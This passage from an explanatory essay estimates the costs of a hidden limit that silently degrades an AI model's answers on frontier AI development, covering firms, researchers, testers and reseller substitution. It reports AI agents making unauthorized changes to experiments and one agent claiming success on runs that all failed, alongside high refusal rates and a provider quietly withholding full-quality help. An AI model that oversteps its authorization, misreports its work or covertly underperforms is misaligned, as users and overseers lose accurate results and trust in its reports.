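| Loss from a failure | $500 | $55 to $500 | $66 to $600 |
| Cost of a check | $2 | $2 to $15 | $2,000 to $15,000 |
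| Value of a withdrawn task | $20 | $8 to $44 | $4,000 to $22,000 |

The total cost is therefore about $6,000 to $38,000, if the firm reacts as strongly as the example assumes. The size of that reaction is the weakest assumption, because nobody has measured how many tasks a firm checks or withdraws after learning of a hidden limit. The 2026 spending data showed no large withdrawal from Anthropic. If the firm withdrew 0.5% of its tasks instead of 5%, it would lose $1,000 on those tasks instead of $10,000. A firm that never heard of the limit would lose nothing from withdrawing tasks.

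Even a weak reaction can cost more than the degraded answers, though. Withdrawing 30 of 10,000 tasks costs as much as the three degraded answers, and so does making 300 extra checks. The exception is a firm with very high stakes, such as the laboratory in the earlier example, which would lose $50,000 on a failed training run. Three degraded answers would cost it $60,000 on average.

### Targeted teams and accidental faults

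Now suppose a team working on the restricted subject also gives the model 10,000 tasks a month, and 30% of them are degraded. Worse answers alone cost the team $600,000 a month (3,000 × 0.4 × $500). This team loses far more by not knowing about the limit than an ordinary firm loses by overreacting to it.

The $600,000 figure assumes that nobody checks the answers. Lijo models a worker who checks for as long as it is worthwhile. In his example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, while a missed defect takes up 600 minutes later. If the team believes that 10% of answers are defective, it should spend about 12 minutes checking each one. If 30% of its requests are degraded, 22% of answers are actually defective, so the same checks miss 2.2 times as many defects as the team expects. The extra defects add about seven minutes per task, which comes to $72,000 a month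 at $60 an hour.

So a careful team might avoid most of the loss without knowing about the limit, although it would already be spending about $120,000 a month on checks. The model also depends on longer checks eventually finding the defect, but a training method that works but isn't the best available would still pass.

Accidental degradation can cost an ordinary firm more than a hidden limit, because it affects many more tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to be less wordy, and a later test showed a 3% drop in performance. If that meant three more failures in every 100 tasks, the firm would have had about 40 extra failures in four days, costing it $20,000. The hidden limit on Fable 5 would take almost three years to cost the firm that much through worse answers.

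### Was it the idea or the assistant?

Some costs are hard to put in dollars because they affect what people can learn from their work. Ready (2026), a small developer who runs a travel app and trains some of its AI components himself, described this problem in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, published the day Fable 5 came out. He wrote that if Claude gave him bad advice on one of those components, he couldn't tell whether the model was confused, his problem had no solution, or a hidden policy had taken effect.

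The same doubt affects experiments. Suppose a researcher gives an idea a 50% chance of working and asks the model to write the test. A bad idea always fails the test, and a good one fails 10% of the time because of ordinary mistakes in the code. One failure should lower her estimate from 50% to 9%. If the provider degrades 30% of such requests and half of the degraded tests fail a good idea, good ideas fail 22% of the time, and she should lower her estimate only to 18%.

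A researcher who doesn't know that the AI's performance is being limited will read too much into a failed test. If she drops every idea that fails once, she will lose 11 of every 50 good ideas instead of five. She could repeat the tests, but if the limit depends on the subject, it will probably affect the second attempt too.

No one has documented an experiment spoiled by Fable 5's hidden limit, which is unsurprising because the limit lasted a few days at most and left no trace in the answers. However, ordinary AI errors have done the same kind of damage in documented cases. *Beyond Execution* (2026) examines AI agents that made unauthorized changes to experiments to get them to run. One agent tested an image-recognition method without the large-scale pretraining it depends on, which lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. Anyone who saw only the score would have blamed the method. In another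 case, none of the nine runs on a set of movement-control tasks finished, but the agent reported success based on a different task.

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) withdraws its own finding that certain families of models were inaccessible, because the evidence did not show whether the failures came from the model, the provider's service, the time limit or the test software. Nobody had hidden anything in this case, but a hidden limit would add another possible cause to rule out, and it would leave no error message.

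### Could testers measure Fable 5?

Independent testers had trouble evaluating Fable 5, but the documented problems came from its visible safeguards and data policy. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on long tasks. It also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the test's private questions for 30 days.

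The scores also depended on how testers treated refusals. Vals AI, a testing company, published two results for Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th.

These are large distortions, but testers could see and correct them. Even when Claude Code recorded a switch only in a separate log, testers could search the log and score each model's answers on their own. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that involved a switch to Opus 4.8.

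If the limit were hidden, testers would have no log to search for it. The 0.03% would hardly affect a general benchmark, but it could badly distort a test of AI research skills, where the limit might cover most questions. A low score could then mean either that the model was weak at AI research or that Anthropic had weakened it. Understanding AI reported critics' fears that academics would be unable to benchmark the model. The argument is sound, but no tester has shown that this happened.

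### Mistakes that nobody reports

Users can't complain about a false positive that they can't see. They also couldn't have worked out from Anthropic's figure of 0.03% how common such mistakes were. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is about frontier development and the safeguard catches it, but it also wrongly flags 0.02% of the rest. It then flags three requests in every 10,000, or 0.03%, and two of those three are harmless. A company could truthfully report that it rarely flags harmless requests, even though most of the requests it flags are harmless.

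People noticed the visible safeguards' mistakes at once. The question "What is protein?" had triggered a downgrade but got a normal answer by the time Understanding AI published its article. For the August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment on them. The safeguards improved again in Fable 5.1, though Anthropic acknowledged that they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

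These improvements show that visible mistakes can be fixed within weeks or months, but not how much users' reports helped. Anthropic could also have looked for hidden false positives by reading a sample of flagged requests. But privacy rules limit what its engineers may read, and a request to speed up a training program may look the same whether it comes from a rival laboratory or a student.

### Research on an unknown model

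The best-documented harm to research comes from resellers. Cai and colleagues had warned that undisclosed substitution could invalidate scientific results, and Zhang and colleagues looked for papers at risk. They began with papers from two major AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects whose published code used a language model through an API. Of these, 21 (23%) used an unofficial reseller. By following the resellers' addresses to other projects, they found 187 papers that relied on 17 such services; 116 of the papers had passed peer review.

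Zhang and colleagues then tested 24 models sold by three of the resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Using resellers' models could distort safety research in either direction. With one technique for getting around Gemini 2.5 Flash's safeguards, Google's own service scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who used a reseller would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was. In a different test, one reseller's version of GPT-5-mini scored twice as high as OpenAI's, though both scores were very low.

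Zhang's team did not repeat the experiments in the 187 papers, so we don't know how many reached wrong conclusions. As an illustration, the team assumes that 30% of the papers need new runs, at a cost per paper of $2,000 in researchers' time and $50 to $500 in fees, for a total of $115,000 to $140,000. The consequences of a wrong result might be much greater than this expense. Papers that used the most popular reseller had more than 5,900 citations by December 2025, and correcting a paper doesn't correct the work that builds on it.

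Hidden model changes are a small part of the problem of reproducing research that uses commercial language models. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) started with 69 software-engineering articles that used OpenAI's services and reproduced only two, both partially. Most of the obstacles, such as missing files, incomplete documentation and faulty code, were unrelated to language models, so most of these studies would have been hard to reproduce even if every provider had been completely open.

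### What are the benefits?

Anthropic wanted its limit to slow down developers who might build dangerous AI systems without adequate safeguards. The $600,000 loss is intended when it falls on one of those developers, but it serves no purpose when Anthropic's system flags a harmless team by mistake.

A visible limit also denies rivals the best model's help, so only the extra protection from secrecy can justify hiding the limit. Secrecy adds protection because a rival that sees no notice may keep relying on bad advice instead of rephrasing the request or taking it to another company. But Anthropic had disclosed the policy on page 13 of its system card, which a well-resourced rival was more likely to read than a student was.

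Nobody has published an estimate of what this protection was worth. If 1,000 firms reacted like the one in the example, the policy would cost them $12.6 million a month. That could be worth it if secrecy made a catastrophe less likely, but there is no evidence on whether it did.

Discovery can also help users who had been trusting the model too much. In the earlier checking example, each $2 check prevents an average loss of $25 from ordinary errors. If the firm's 1,000 extra checks cover work that nobody had been checking, they prevent $25,000 in losses from those errors. After paying all the costs in the first table, the firm is $12,400 better off.

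Little of this gain is due to the degradation, since the firm could have had it earlier by measuring its ordinary error rate. A firm that already makes the $2 check would lose money by adding a second check, which costs $15 and saves $12.50. Over 1,000 second checks, it would lose $2,500.

Too much trust can waste much more time than too little. In Lijo's model, a worker who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it really does loses about 34 minutes per task, including the loss from missed errors. A worker who thinks it makes ten times as many loses about seven minutes. Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer that checked briefs written by another AI model. When he told the reviewer that the writer made a tenth of its real number of errors, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when he gave it the true rate. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs,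 compared with none at the true rate. People may behave differently, but the result fits the experiments in which they kept accepting bad advice until someone gave them feedback.

Withdrawing work can also help if the model was slowing people down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025. Today's tools are far better, so that average may no longer apply. It is also hard to pick the right tasks to withdraw. Lijo reanalysed METR's data and found that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

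### The same firm with notices

Suppose instead that the provider puts a notice on each of the firm's three degraded answers. The firm resends those requests to a rival model, which costs $2 per request. The rival fails 20% of the time, as in an earlier example, compared with 50% for degraded answers and 10% for normal ones. The firm handles its other 9,997 tasks as before.

| | No notices | Notices |
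|---|---|---|
| Worse answers | $600 | $150 |
| Extra checking or resending | $2,000 | $6 |
| Withdrawn work | $10,000 | $0 |
| Total | $12,600 | $156 |

Notices remove almost all the cost of the firm's reaction, but a quarter of the cost of worse answers remains because the rival model is not as good as the unrestricted one. For the targeted team, the loss falls from $600,000 to $156,000, which includes the cost of resending 3,000 requests. The team still loses money because of the restriction itself, which was Howard's original complaint.

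The firm also has to believe that every degraded answer carries a notice. If it stayed suspicious enough to keep half of its extra checks and withdrawals, it would still lose about $6,000 a month.

A visible limit may also flag more requests than a hidden one. Anthropic wrote in its revised system card that it had prioritized wide coverage over precision to launch Fable 5 sooner. At $52 for each flagged request, the visible limit would cost the firm as much as the hidden one if it flagged about 240 requests a month, or 2.4%. That is 80 times as many as the hidden limit affected, so the visible limit could produce many false positives before it cost more. But broad safeguards can flag more than 2.4% of requests. Fable 5's visible safeguards together affected about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, and at that rate they would cost the firm about $42,000 a month.

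Notices would reduce the damage to research more reliably. A researcher could set aside a failed experiment if the code came with a notice, a tester could score the flagged answers separately, and a user could report a mistake. Notices wouldn't help with a fault the provider hasn't found, such as the instruction that made Claude Code worse for four days in April.
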